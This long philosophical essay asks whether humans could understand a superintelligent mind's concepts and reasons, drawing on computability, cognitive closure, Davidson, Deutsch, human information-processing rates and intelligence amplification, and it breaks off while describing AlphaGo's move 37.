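In 2012, the same branch of mathematics produced an argument that no machine will surpass us in kind, even though its premises leave room for minds above ours. The premises are that minds, whether human or artificial, exchange information with their surroundings, change over time, and may receive information that no algorithm could have produced. Such minds can in theory solve problems that no Turing machine can, and they form an endless hierarchy in which each level can solve more problems than the levels below it.

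The mathematics shows that the extra information exists but gives no method for finding it. A mind that needs the answer to an unsolvable problem in order to become more powerful therefore has no way to get that answer.

The next step in the argument is to estimate where human intelligence lies. A machine can test whether a program stops by first answering "it runs for ever", then changing its answer to "it stops" if the program does. Its final answer is always correct, but while the first answer stands, an observer can never be sure that it is final. Human mathematicians also change their minds in this way while working on a hard problem. The suggested limit of human-level intelligence is a class of problems known as Σ₂, which includes the halting problem and others that a machine could settle only in this unsatisfactory sense.

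Faster computers would help little with the hardest of these. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a six-state machine that runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it stops. If a computer could run the longest-running five-state machine that halts in one second, its speed would have to double about 121,000 times before it could run the six-state machine in the same time, and a seventh state would require even more doublings. The exponential progress that Kurzweil expects would therefore not take machines past the limits of computation. On this view, future machines will solve the problems that humans can solve in principle, only much faster and more reliably.

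This argument has some weight against strong superhumanity because it places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks a machine could do a kind of reasoning that we can't. It bears mainly on whether we could understand such a mind, but only indirectly, since two minds might solve the same problems using different concepts. Its placement of human intelligence is also a conjecture, and an upper limit on what people can do doesn't show that they reach it.

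The argument also sets a far higher standard for superintelligence than Bostrom's definition does. It requires a machine to solve problems that humans could not solve even with unlimited time and paper. But a machine that took an afternoon to work out a plan that would take us a million years would easily meet Bostrom's definition, and it would do so within the limits set by the theory of computation.

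## Whether some concepts are beyond the human mind

The theory of computation does not settle whether people could grasp the concepts that make up a superior mind's thoughts. In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers developed the main arguments about whether some concepts are beyond us, but they were thinking about language and consciousness, not machines.

A concept is beyond the human mind only if no human could ever acquire it, however long they studied and whoever taught them. A concept that nobody has yet may still be within our reach. No one in 1700 had the concept of an electron, but physicists later worked it out, and teenagers now learn it in school.

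### McGinn's argument about consciousness

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if none of its ways of forming concepts could ever let it grasp that property. A mind can be closed to a theory in the same way. Monkeys presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, but electrons exist, so a mind's inability to grasp something is not evidence that the thing doesn't exist. The limits of the senses don't always limit thought. We can't see radio waves, but we have a concept of them because we can form hypotheses about things we don't perceive.

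McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of sense impressions, as the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume believed human ideas are. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about humans, but that a mind like this could never think about atoms. It might notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls when heated, and wonder why, but it could never arrive at the explanation, which involves particles too small to perceive. The physical world would always seem mysterious to it, even though nothing about the gas is mysterious.

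McGinn believes that we are in this position with consciousness. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience. Otherwise consciousness would be a miracle.
2. Introspection doesn't reveal this property. People can attend to a pain as closely as they like without noticing how it depends on nerve cells.
3. Looking at the brain doesn't reveal it either. The senses show us things arranged in space, and no spatial arrangement seems able to explain an experience.
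4. Nor can we infer it from what we see in the brain, because explaining physical observations only ever requires more physical concepts. We arrived at the concept of a molecule, for example, by imagining much smaller versions of objects we can see.
5. We form all our concepts of the brain and of consciousness in these ways, so we are cognitively closed to the property that links them.

McGinn adds an argument from bats, which find their way by echoes. A complete theory of how brains produce experience would cover bats, and anyone who understood it would know what a bat's experience is like. He thinks that nobody can know this without having such experiences. He concludes that even if we could explain our own consciousness, we could not explain a bat's.

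The fourth step is the weakest. Researchers who study consciousness ask people what they are experiencing and compare the answers with brain measurements, so experience is part of what their theories have to explain. McGinn could reply that this yields only correlations and that no one would understand why they hold. But he thinks no one ever will mainly because he cannot conceive of a property that would remove the mystery, and he invites readers to try. Many people once found it just as hard to imagine how mere matter could be alive.

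Daniel Dennett reviewed McGinn's later book in *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991) and counted seven uses of "seem" in one crucial two-page stretch of the argument. McGinn had also described the kind of concept that would solve the problem, one that belongs neither to introspection nor to the brain's physical hardware. Dennett replied that cognitive scientists were already developing such concepts when they described the mind as software, and that McGinn had not looked at them closely. Dennett's claim that these concepts can explain consciousness is controversial, but McGinn needs to show that they can't.

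Even if McGinn is right, his argument offers little support to people who expect a superintelligence to understand what we cannot. He says that consciousness baffles us because of the type of problem it is, not its size, and that the answer might be simple. Greater general intelligence would therefore not help our descendants, even if they had enormous frontal lobes, as long as they still formed their concepts through perception and introspection. The same would presumably be true of a machine that thought as we do but much faster. McGinn can just about imagine a mind that would escape the limit by thinking about brains and experiences without relying on either faculty, somewhat as we think about numbers. But he leaves open whether such a mind is possible, and says he would not be surprised if no mind could solve the problem.

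### Problems, mysteries and bounded minds

McGinn took the general idea of closure from the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), Chomsky divided the questions that puzzle us into problems, which human minds are in principle equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. He bases this division on biology. As McGinn (1994) describes his view, the mind is a biologically given system of special-purpose parts. A structure good for one purpose is often bad for another, as a hand that can grip a branch is useless as a wing. Chomsky suggests that the faculties that make us good at some kinds of thinking may make us poor at others. McGinn adds that our talent for understanding matter in motion may prevent us from understanding consciousness.

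It is difficult to tell which questions are mysteries. According to Dennett, Chomsky considers free will one of them. In 1989, McGinn disagreed because he thought that there was no hidden answer and that the concept of free will was incoherent. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) report in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that by 1993 he had added free will and the self to the questions that our way of thinking cannot answer. A question may go unanswered for centuries because the answer is beyond us, because it has no answer, or because nobody has had the right idea yet, and the people working on it cannot easily tell which.

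In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argues more generally that every mind has a definite structure that determines which hypotheses it can form, and that nothing guarantees the true hypothesis about a given subject will be among them. He therefore calls any such mind "epistemically bounded".

This makes limits seem likely, but a fixed structure can still allow a very wide range of abilities. A universal Turing machine has a fixed list of rules and definite limits, yet no other Turing machine can compute anything that it can't. So we can accept Fodor's conclusion that human minds are bounded without accepting that some other mind can think what we can't. The argument for limits also applies to superintelligences. If a machine's structure differed from ours, humans and the machine might each have concepts that the other lacked.

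### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel argues in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be aspects of reality we could never conceive. Terence Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, sets out the reasoning. Nagel imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine. They have general ideas such as existence and truth but will never understand many things. If they supposed that some truths were beyond them, they would be right, and we know this because we understand some of those truths ourselves. Nagel then imagines beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above these people's. Such beings might conceive of things we never could, and we would be wrong to rule this out merely because we cannot say what those things are.

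Nagel's comparison with people who keep a nine-year-old's mind for life is better than the usual ones with animals, because these people can talk, learn and wonder about their own limits. A questioner on AskPhilosophers doubted his reported example that nine-year-olds cannot understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. The questioner suggested that nine-year-olds, who are very clever, may lack only time and information, and that someone who kept a nine-year-old's brain for sixty years and went on learning might eventually understand the equations. Nagel avoids this objection by stipulating that the people in his example cannot understand them. The example therefore illustrates what it would mean for a mind to have such a limit, but doesn't show that adult human minds have one.

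### Davidson on untranslatable thought

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson seems to rule out the most extreme form of Nagel's possibility. A conceptual scheme is a system of concepts that people use to make sense of their experience. Davidson ties schemes to languages, so two groups can have different schemes only if they cannot translate each other's languages. He then asks whether we could make sense of a language that could not be translated into ours at all.

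We would need some reason to call it a language at all. One suggestion is that its speakers use it to organise the world. But organising something means arranging the things in it. A person can organise a closet by sorting the shoes and shirts, but would be baffled if told to organise the closet without moving its contents. To see the speakers as organising the world, we would have to recognise at least some of the objects they sort, and we could then begin to translate.

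Another suggestion is that their beliefs fit all the evidence there could ever be. Davidson says this is only a roundabout way of calling those beliefs true. The alien scheme would then have to be "largely true but not translatable", and he thinks we cannot understand truth independently of translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a theory of truth for a language must produce a statement of a certain form for every sentence in it. For German, one such statement is that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half translates the German sentence into English. If we could not translate a sentence, we could not complete the statement for it.

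Davidson also considers whether we could identify an alien conceptual scheme indirectly. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. They might tell us so, but we would then wonder whether we had understood them correctly. This doubt would be reasonable at first, but if we had traded with the Saturnians for a century and our translations had worked for prices, weather and engineering, it would be odd to doubt those translations only when the subject was Plutonian.

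Nagel takes Davidson to hold that nothing can exist unless we could conceive of it. He replies that nine-year-olds could repeat Davidson's argument in their own language and wrongly conclude that no truth was beyond them. Edward objects that this only explains why Davidson's conclusion is hard to believe. Nagel does not examine Davidson's appeal to Tarski, so he never says where the argument goes wrong.

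A likely fault in Davidson's argument is that Tarski's condition concerns what a person must do to state a theory of truth. Someone who cannot translate a sentence cannot write the theory's line for it, but the sentence can still be true. A child watching an engineer check the calculations for a bridge can sensibly believe they are correct without understanding them. Davidson might reply that the child relies on adults who can read the calculations, and that no human could do the same for an untranslatable thought. But the child doesn't seem to need a different notion of truth if the engineer is the last person alive who understands the calculations.

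Edward also argues that Davidson never denied that some truths may be too hard for us. He imagines a child who knows the rules of chess and asks why a player has resigned. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but the child doesn't understand. Tests show that the child can follow simple cases but will never be able to follow complicated ones, despite knowing every word and having every concept in the explanation. Similarly, we might be able to translate everything a superior being said into English and still find some of the sentences impossible to understand.

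The child fails to comprehend because they have difficulty holding a long explanation together, not because they lack a concept, so this isn't a failure of grasp in the strict sense. Paper, diagrams or a slower teacher might help with that difficulty, although Edward stipulates that nothing will help this child.

### When translation is only partial

Even if Davidson's argument against a wholly alien scheme succeeds, most of the worry remains, because a superior mind might share our concepts of rain, steel and money and have others that we could not acquire. Davidson accepts that a language may have simple words with no equivalent in another language. We can make sense of such failures of translation when they are local, because we understand enough of the surrounding talk to see where they occur.

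Davidson doubts that we could be sure a difference between people lay in their concepts rather than their beliefs. If a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl", she may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or she may use the word "yawl" differently. We decide by assuming she is right about most things and choosing the interpretation that makes better sense of her. Davidson thinks we must make this assumption about anyone we want to understand, and that no general rule separates differences in belief from differences in concepts. He concludes that we could never have grounds for deciding that other people's concepts or beliefs were *radically* unlike ours.

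This conclusion threatens the idea of a superior mind much less than it may appear to. Early in the paper, Davidson says that he will neglect cases where one group can translate the other's language but not the reverse. Those cases matter here, because a superior mind could presumably understand everything we said. It could discuss most subjects with us in English and tell us when it had reached something that English could not express. We might not believe it, but the claim would make sense.

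Suppose such a mind looked after a bridge and reported that the bridge must close on Thursday because its "gleb" had fallen to nine. If we could translate everything except "gleb", we would still know that the bridge had to close on Thursday. After a few years, engineers might discover that the gleb always fell before a cable snapped, and start to use the word correctly. They would then have part of the concept, much as many people know that a falling barometer means bad weather without knowing why. Davidson's argument doesn't settle whether they could acquire the rest, which would depend on what the concept was.

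### Questions nobody can ask

Dennett accepts that some phenomena may always be beyond human understanding, but he thinks philosophers underestimate how far we can extend our minds. He says nobody could grasp long division, let alone calculus or photosynthesis, without pencil and paper or a blackboard. We do much of our thinking with tools we built for the purpose, most importantly language, and computers now let researchers consider hypotheses they could not have framed before. What the unaided brain can do is therefore a poor guide to what people can come to understand.

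Dennett also finds the monkey a poor example of our situation. The monkey doesn't understand the answers to questions about electrons, but it doesn't understand the questions either, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". We do understand the questions about consciousness, and McGinn discusses them very well. Dennett says that to make his case, McGinn should produce a real creature that definitely understands some question and definitely cannot understand the answer. McGinn's example of a mind that cannot think about atoms would fit, but it is imaginary. McGinn also says that a man born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red, but Dennett replies that McGinn assumes this without arguing for it.

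Dennett's test requires proof of a permanent inability to understand, which is very hard to provide even for humans. Millions of people understand what Fermat's last theorem states but could not follow Wiles's proof of it. Most of them have never spent ten years studying the relevant mathematics, so we don't know which of them are incapable of understanding the proof and which are only untrained.

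Dennett also uses Chomsky's and Fodor's own views on language against them. Both have praised the brain's capacity to parse an infinite number of sentences, and Dennett asks why we couldn't then understand the sentences stating the solutions to the supposed mysteries. But people can parse a sentence without understanding it, as Edward's chess player shows, and the solution might need words for concepts we can't acquire. Fodor holds that all our concepts are innate, which Dennett mocks by pointing out that Aristotle must then have had the concept of an airplane and never used it. If Fodor is right, our concepts are fixed at birth, but nobody could tell how many we have from the ones people have used so far.

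The best answer to Dennett's point about the monkey is that there may also be questions we cannot ask. A monkey is not baffled by electrons because it doesn't know there is anything to understand, and we would not be baffled by questions we could not ask. Our ability to state the questions about consciousness is therefore a reason to hope that we can answer them, but it isn't evidence about questions that nobody could ever think of.

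If a superior mind visibly acted on the answers to questions we could not think of, those questions could not stay wholly hidden from us. We might not be able to ask what it was thinking about, but we could ask why it had closed a bridge, for example. A monkey probably can't ask why people build power stations, but humans can ask for the reason behind anything they notice, even when they have no idea what sort of reason it might be.

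### How much the arguments establish

The claim that some concepts are beyond us can mean at least three things:

1. Some truths are closed to human minds.
2. The truths that matter for a superior mind's conduct are closed to us.
3. If truths are closed to us, we could never know that they are.

Fodor's and Nagel's arguments make it a serious possibility that humans cannot grasp some truths. Fodor gives a reason to expect any mind to have limits, and Nagel shows that a creature with our general ideas could be right to suspect that it has such limits. What it is like to be a bat is perhaps the best actual example, if Dennett is wrong to doubt it. Davidson rules out at most a mind with no thoughts we could understand. But someone could accept all this and still expect to understand most of what a superior mind did and why, because the only truths beyond us might be about bat experience or the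 nature of consciousness.

None of these arguments gives us reason to think that the truths a superior mind acts on would be among those closed to us. McGinn's argument suggests the opposite in the one case he examines, consciousness. He holds that we can't discover the property that produces consciousness because we never need it to explain anything physical. A machine's actions, such as sending a message, moving a robot arm or buying a factory, are physical events. If McGinn is right, people could explain them without the concept that is closed to us. The explanation might be far too long for anyone to follow, but that would be a limit of time and memory.

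A truth about another mind that humans cannot grasp may matter little for predicting what that mind will do. Zoologists may never know what echolocation is like for a bat, but they can work out how it uses echoes to find a moth, and they can predict that it will turn towards one. Similarly, a machine might value some experience that no human could have or imagine. We could not grasp what was good about it, but we might still learn what the machine would do to get more of it. McGinn himself thinks that we are good at understanding action in terms of beliefs and desires, even though we cannot explain how anyone comes to be conscious.

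Chomsky comes closer to the claim about conduct with his suggestion, reported by McGinn, that the causes of behaviour might always be a mystery to human investigators. If so, we could never fully explain why a superintelligence acted as it did. But the same would be true of a bus driver, and passengers still know where the bus is going. To show that a superior mind would be harder to predict, someone would have to argue that its plans depend on concepts no human could learn, in subjects like engineering or strategy. Nagel's superior beings might have concepts we couldn't learn, but he gives no reason to think those concepts would be about such subjects.

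We might be able to know that some truths are closed to us without knowing which ones. A reviewer in Inference imagines a realist who insists that some truths will never be known and, when asked for an example, can only reply that we can't know, because that is the point. This is awkward but not contradictory, since a librarian can know that some books will never find a reader without knowing which ones. McGinn goes further than the realist, because he thinks he has identified a particular question whose answer is closed to us. *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* considers the hope behind this project, that we might find the limits of our own minds from within and stop working on questions that lie beyond them. If McGinn's argument succeeded, we could sometimes know where those limits were.

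Davidson, who rejects the idea of radically different conceptual schemes, gives the best reason to doubt that we could identify a concept in another mind that is closed to ours. If a superior mind said something that made no sense to us, we would have to decide whether it had a concept we lacked, held a strange belief, or had made a mistake. If it managed to teach us the concept, we would know that the concept had been within our reach. If it failed repeatedly, the reason might still be poor teaching rather than a limit of our minds.

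## Whether humans can understand anything that can be explained

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. If this universality thesis is true, a superintelligence might think faster than we do and remember more, but it could not have an idea that we could never understand. If it repeatedly failed to teach us a concept, Deutsch would blame the explanation rather than the human brain.

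### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In his reply, reproduced in the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, Deutsch argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the shortfall, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something that no tool could supply, then Rees is claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". Deutsch thinks that accepting such a claim would leave us no reason to have given up myths like the Greek one in which winter comes because Persephone has returned to the underworld.

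The claim about tools depends on the theory of computation. Deutsch explained the connection to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, and his reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it can run any program.
2. Every other mind works by running some program.
3. So a human brain with enough time and memory can run the program of any other mind.
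4. People can add speed and memory to their own thinking with the same technology that makes the other mind fast.
5. So humans can understand whatever any other mind understands.

Rees might object that another creature could have special hardware for concepts we lack. Deutsch answers with the example of someone born without whatever part of the brain enables people to love. That part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed the same signals and released the same chemicals could therefore replace it, and the person could then love.

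The problem with the argument is its last line, because running a program is different from understanding what it does. John Searle illustrated this in 1980 with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People pass him questions in Chinese, he uses the rules to find which symbols to copy out in reply, and his answers make sense to a Chinese reader. He has run the program correctly without knowing what the conversation was about. Similarly, a person with enough paper and a few million years could work through a superintelligence's program one step at a time and learn what it decided, but she might not understand why.

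Some philosophers answer that the man is only one part of the room, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Even if they are right, this does not help Deutsch. The question was whether the person with the paper would understand, and if she is only the clerk in a larger system, that system is one more mind she doesn't understand. Einstein remarked, "My pencil and I are more clever than I," but a commenter in the online discussion thinks his case was different because the important results went from the paper back into his head, where he could reason with them further. The same commenter imagines teaching Boolean logic to a kindergarten child, who could learn to move the symbols correctly but would not know why he was doing it, and could not work out the rules again if he forgot them.

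Deutsch told Patel that the argument also has a second half, about software, and his view of apes shows how much depends on it. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a fully human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. If so, a chimpanzee is capable of quantum theory in much the same sense that the first four lines show we are capable of a superintelligence's thoughts. Any difference between humans and chimpanzees that matters here must then be in the programs they run. Deutsch believes that humans run a program that can create explanations of any kind, and that our ancestors acquired it in a single jump. He may be right, but he puts this forward tentatively, and the theory of computation does not support it.

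His charge of superstition is fair against anyone who merely says that a phenomenon is beyond us, since people can say that about anything. But it doesn't apply to McGinn, who thinks consciousness has a natural explanation that we can't grasp. Another commenter adds that what we have understood so far can't show that we are universal, because it wouldn't include anything that no human could think of.

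Patel said that between 21% and 24% of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and cannot do such things as add up a bank deposit slip. To test the thesis, he asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, except for people with serious brain defects, but they would first have to learn much of the surrounding culture. They would also have to want to, just as someone who would like to speak Mandarin won't learn it without wanting it enough to study. Patel replied that identical twins who grow up apart get similar IQ scores, and Deutsch answered that researchers can't control for everything about an upbringing. If culture and motivation can explain so many failures to learn, it is hard to see which failure could count against the thesis.

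### Bare brains and extended ones

A more modest case for optimism relies on history instead of computation. Philosophers who think some truths are closed to us usually ask what a single brain could understand unaided. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, reply that people hardly ever think unaided. We cannot detect X-rays with our bare senses, but we can with film, and nobody concludes that X-rays are closed to us. Writing, mathematics and computers extend thought in the same way, as Dennett argued against McGinn. No climate scientist could work out the behaviour of the atmosphere in her head. Like Sullivan's Boeing 747, the discovery of the Higgs boson is probably too much for any one person to understand in full, but Boudry and colleagues say that the scientific community understands it collectively.

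Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago to report on our prospects. Because human brains had evolved among medium-sized objects that moved slowly in weak gravity, the visitors might well have concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time or quantum physics unless their biology changed. They would have been wrong, since humans came to understand both with hardly any change in their biology. Boudry and colleagues suggest that an animal's mind may be like an adding machine, which can only add, while human thought is more like a programmable computer, which people can keep extending with new programs and more memory.

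They also distinguish two kinds of access that McGinn and Chomsky tend to conflate. We have *representational* access to something if we can develop an accurate theory of it, and *imaginative* access if we can grasp that theory intuitively. Take, for example, a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Dragging a square out of its own plane makes a cube and doubles the 4 corners to 8. Dragging a cube in a fourth direction makes a tesseract and doubles the 8 corners to 16. The moving cube has 12 edges at the start and 12 at the end, and each of its 8 corners traces out a new one, so a tesseract has 32 edges. Anyone can follow this calculation, although probably no one can picture the resulting shape.

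Quantum theory is the most important example. It gives each possible outcome of an experiment a number called an amplitude, and squaring the amplitude's size gives the probability of that outcome. Suppose a particle can reach a certain spot through either of two slits, with an amplitude of 0.5 through one and −0.5 through the other. With only one slit open, it arrives there 25% of the time. With both open, the amplitudes add to zero, so it never arrives. Nobody has a comfortable picture of how opening a second route could stop a particle from arriving, and the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics. Yet physicists use the theory to make extremely accurate predictions. As *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* argues, McGinn's bewilderment about consciousness is therefore poor evidence that a true theory of it is out of reach.

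A physicist who uses the concept of an amplitude correctly seems to grasp it, even if no picture comes to mind. The pictures also improve with practice. According to Boudry and colleagues, beginners have to trust the mathematics, while experts can often feel that an answer is wrong before they calculate it. People develop this intuition partly through analogies, and one analogy can lead to the next. Rutherford explained the atom by comparing it with the solar system, and Newton had already used an imaginary cannonball, fired sideways from a mountaintop, to explain how planets stay in orbit.

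All these examples come from problems that people managed to solve, so anything beyond us would be missing from the list. Boudry and colleagues want anyone who calls a problem an eternal mystery to prove that no possible combination of tools could bring us closer to solving it. Nobody could prove that or its opposite, and Boudry and colleagues accept that some theories may never be fully understood. They expect any limit to be less like a wall than a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last.

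Their examples also include some in which a machine does most of the thinking. In *The end of science*, Riegler (1998) hoped that computers would carry science past the limits of human reasoning through "externalized deductions". These can give us answers we could not have reached ourselves. But as machines do more of the deduction, the scientist who reads the answer understands less of how it was reached, and becomes more like the man in Searle's room, who follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language.

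### Ten bits a second

For somebody in a hurry, an explanation that takes too long to absorb may be as useless as one that can't be understood, so it matters how quickly people can take explanations in. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, and Meister told The Transmitter that the figure can be thought of as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. A fast typist, for example, hits about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so she produces about ten bits a second. How hard she hits the keys isn't counted, because it doesn't change the text.

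*On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that the estimate averages over activities such as speaking, reading, memorising digits and solving Rubik's cubes. The senses gather data far faster. Each of the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in an eye puts out about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion. Other ways of counting give somewhat higher rates for language. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and 13 for the words.

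At 10 bits per second, a billion-bit explanation would take just over three years to read without sleep, or nine and a half years at eight hours a day. Even at 39 bits per second, it would take ten months without a break. A billion bits would fill about 2,000 books of half a million letters each. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) estimates that someone who read two books a week for seventy years would finish 7,280, which is fewer than four such explanations. A trillion-bit explanation would take more than 3,000 years to read at 10 bits per second.

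These estimates may be too pessimistic, because the figure of 10 bits per second measures how fast people turn what they perceive into chosen actions. People may absorb more than they act on, and Zheng and Meister expect many readers to object to the figure. Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the figure does not rule out a faster stream of thought that never affects behaviour, though nobody has measured one. Even if people understood ten times as fast as they act, the trillion-bit explanation would still take about three centuries.

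Another difficulty is that working memory limits how much a person can consider at once. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. What counts as an item depends on what the person already knows. Most people would struggle to remember ten random letters, but N-A-S-A-F-B-I-C-I-A is easy for anyone who sees NASA, FBI and CIA in it. Psychologists call such a group a chunk, and experts have larger chunks than beginners. However, *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels* describes an experiment in which people took extra time to recall what was inside a chunk, apparently because they had to fetch it from long-term memory.

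Writing things down partly overcomes the limit on how much a person can keep in mind at once. Suppose a plan depends on forty considerations. A patient reader could use a table to check how each of the 780 pairs interacts. But if the plan works only because of how all forty act together, she could check every pair and still not see why it works.

### Whether explanations get shorter

Whether the reader faces a billion bits depends on how much a superintelligence could shorten its explanations. Some subjects can be shortened enormously. A harbour has about 70,000 high tides in a century, and a table of them would fill a thick book. Anyone who knows how the moon and sun pull on the sea can calculate nearly all of them from a few dozen pairs of measurements for that harbour, apart from the effects of weather. A telephone directory can hardly be shortened at all, because people's names don't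 determine their numbers.

Understanding can also take far less work than computing. The Ackermann function is defined by three short rules, but its values grow so fast that A(4,2) has 19,729 digits. In the discussion of Deutsch, one commenter says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could probably compute A(5,5) and still not understand the result. He adds that people can understand some things without computing them, and a student can see why the Ackermann function grows so fast after calculating a few small values. The gap between computing and understanding therefore weakens Deutsch's argument from universal computers but helps his conclusion, because our slowness matters much less if we can understand a superintelligence's reasons without repeating its calculations.

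An explanation can be shorter still if the listener already knows a lot. Jiang points out that a brief remark between people who share a language and history can convey a great deal, because it only has to update what they both know. A physics student may need weeks to learn what an amplitude is, but afterwards her teachers can refer to it in one word. If a superintelligence kept reusing the same few hundred unfamiliar concepts, humans could learn them once and then follow it much more quickly, but they would have to keep learning new ones if each decision needed them.

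Dividing the work among many people also depends on summaries, because otherwise nobody knows more than a small part. A thousand readers could get through a billion bits in 28 hours. If each then wrote a 1,000-bit summary, about 200 words, one person could read all the summaries in another 28 hours. This works only if each part can be cut to a thousandth of its length without losing what the other parts depend on. If a conspiracy involved one odd detail from each of a thousand parts, the summaries would probably leave those details out.

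Nobody knows whether a superintelligence's reasons could be condensed into a short explanation. Vinge's superhuman with extraordinarily good intuition might base each decision on millions of faint clues, none of which mattered much alone. We might never get an account of such a decision that was both short and complete, even though we could understand every clue.

### Enlarging the mind

If some explanations can't be shortened enough for human minds to hold, people might try to increase the capacity of those minds. In his 1993 essay, Vinge called this "intelligence amplification" and thought it a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building a machine from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He believed it had begun without most people noticing, and thought someone with a PhD and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written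 intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and linking brains directly to machines. By 1998 he agreed that amplification might be slow to develop, and he ranked it joint third among the outcomes he thought likely, behind a sudden takeoff through networks of small devices and no singularity at all.

Kurzweil made the same hope central to his forecast. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicts that people will merge with their machines and eventually do most of their thinking outside the biological brain. If so, humans would not face a separate race of superior minds that they could not understand.

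A fast link to a computer would not be enough. Vinge estimated that a connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second. At that rate, our billion-bit explanation would arrive in 17 minutes, but the person would not necessarily understand it. The eye already takes in over a billion bits per second, of which only about ten affect what a person does. Jiang therefore distinguishes between the signals an interface can carry, the brain states it can reliably read or produce, and what the person can use. Extra electrodes help most when they bypass an injury. After that, the person's rate of thinking increasingly sets the limit. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that someone using an extremely advanced implant might communicate at about the speed of a phone call.

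Jiang also doubts that engineers can easily speed up thinking itself. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume, but the brain's rhythms stayed much the same, possibly because the muscles they control still work at the same speed. This is some evidence for Jiang's view, but it covers only brains that evolved to control bodies. Jiang's other main example, that nobody could upload the ability to play the piano, concerns physical skills and leaves open whether an implant could supply knowledge of facts. Still, connecting devices to the brain would probably not be enough to let us follow a superintelligence, and we would also have to change how the brain works.

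Damien Sullivan described a gentler kind of enlargement in the 1998 debate. At first, people had to think up, evaluate and remember possibilities in their heads. They later used paper for much of the remembering, and then computers for much of the evaluating, which left them free to have ideas. Sullivan calls the next step "obvious", presumably meaning that machines would have the ideas as well. A team of humans and machines might then understand everything, even if its human members understood very little.

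Michael Lorrey was more optimistic about the singularity. In a message that Finney and colleagues reproduce, he argued that it is the horizon of what people can currently imagine. As people approach it, technology makes them more intelligent and lets them see further, so the horizon recedes and nobody ever reaches it. What seems incomprehensible to us will seem normal to our enhanced descendants, who will wonder about a more distant future. But Lorrey also expected that people who fell too many upgrades behind would become obsolete, and that societies living side by side would be incomprehensible to one another.

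Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see a horizon, but he kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. First, he thought the change would probably be greater than anything the flexible human mind had coped with at earlier horizons. Second, he argued that someone walking towards a horizon must still be the same person on arrival. He thought the change from a four-cell embryo to a child was too great to call a mere improvement of the embryo. He had raised the same worry in 1993, when he asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown vastly greater could have with "the soul that it was originally".

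The embryo comparison makes his point look stronger than it is, because an embryo has no thoughts or memories for the child to keep. A woman of forty understands many things that she could not have understood at five, yet we still consider her the same person. If an enhanced mind grew gradually and kept its memories, it might be more like her than like the embryo. But her understanding of a mortgage doesn't make it understandable to a five-year-old. Similarly, if an enhanced person came to understand a superintelligence, that would not make it understandable to anyone today, or to a neighbour who refused the enhancement. The neighbour would have to take the enhanced person's word for what the machine was doing. Vinge's best case offered unaltered people only "benign treatment".

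## What people have understood of machines that already surpass them

Professional Go players have faced far stronger machines since 2016, and no human can now compete with machines at Go or chess. Researchers have studied how much people have learned from these machines. The results mainly concern whether people can explain a superior machine's choices afterwards and grasp the concepts behind them.

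### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. The move astonished Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo won that game, and it won the match four games to one.

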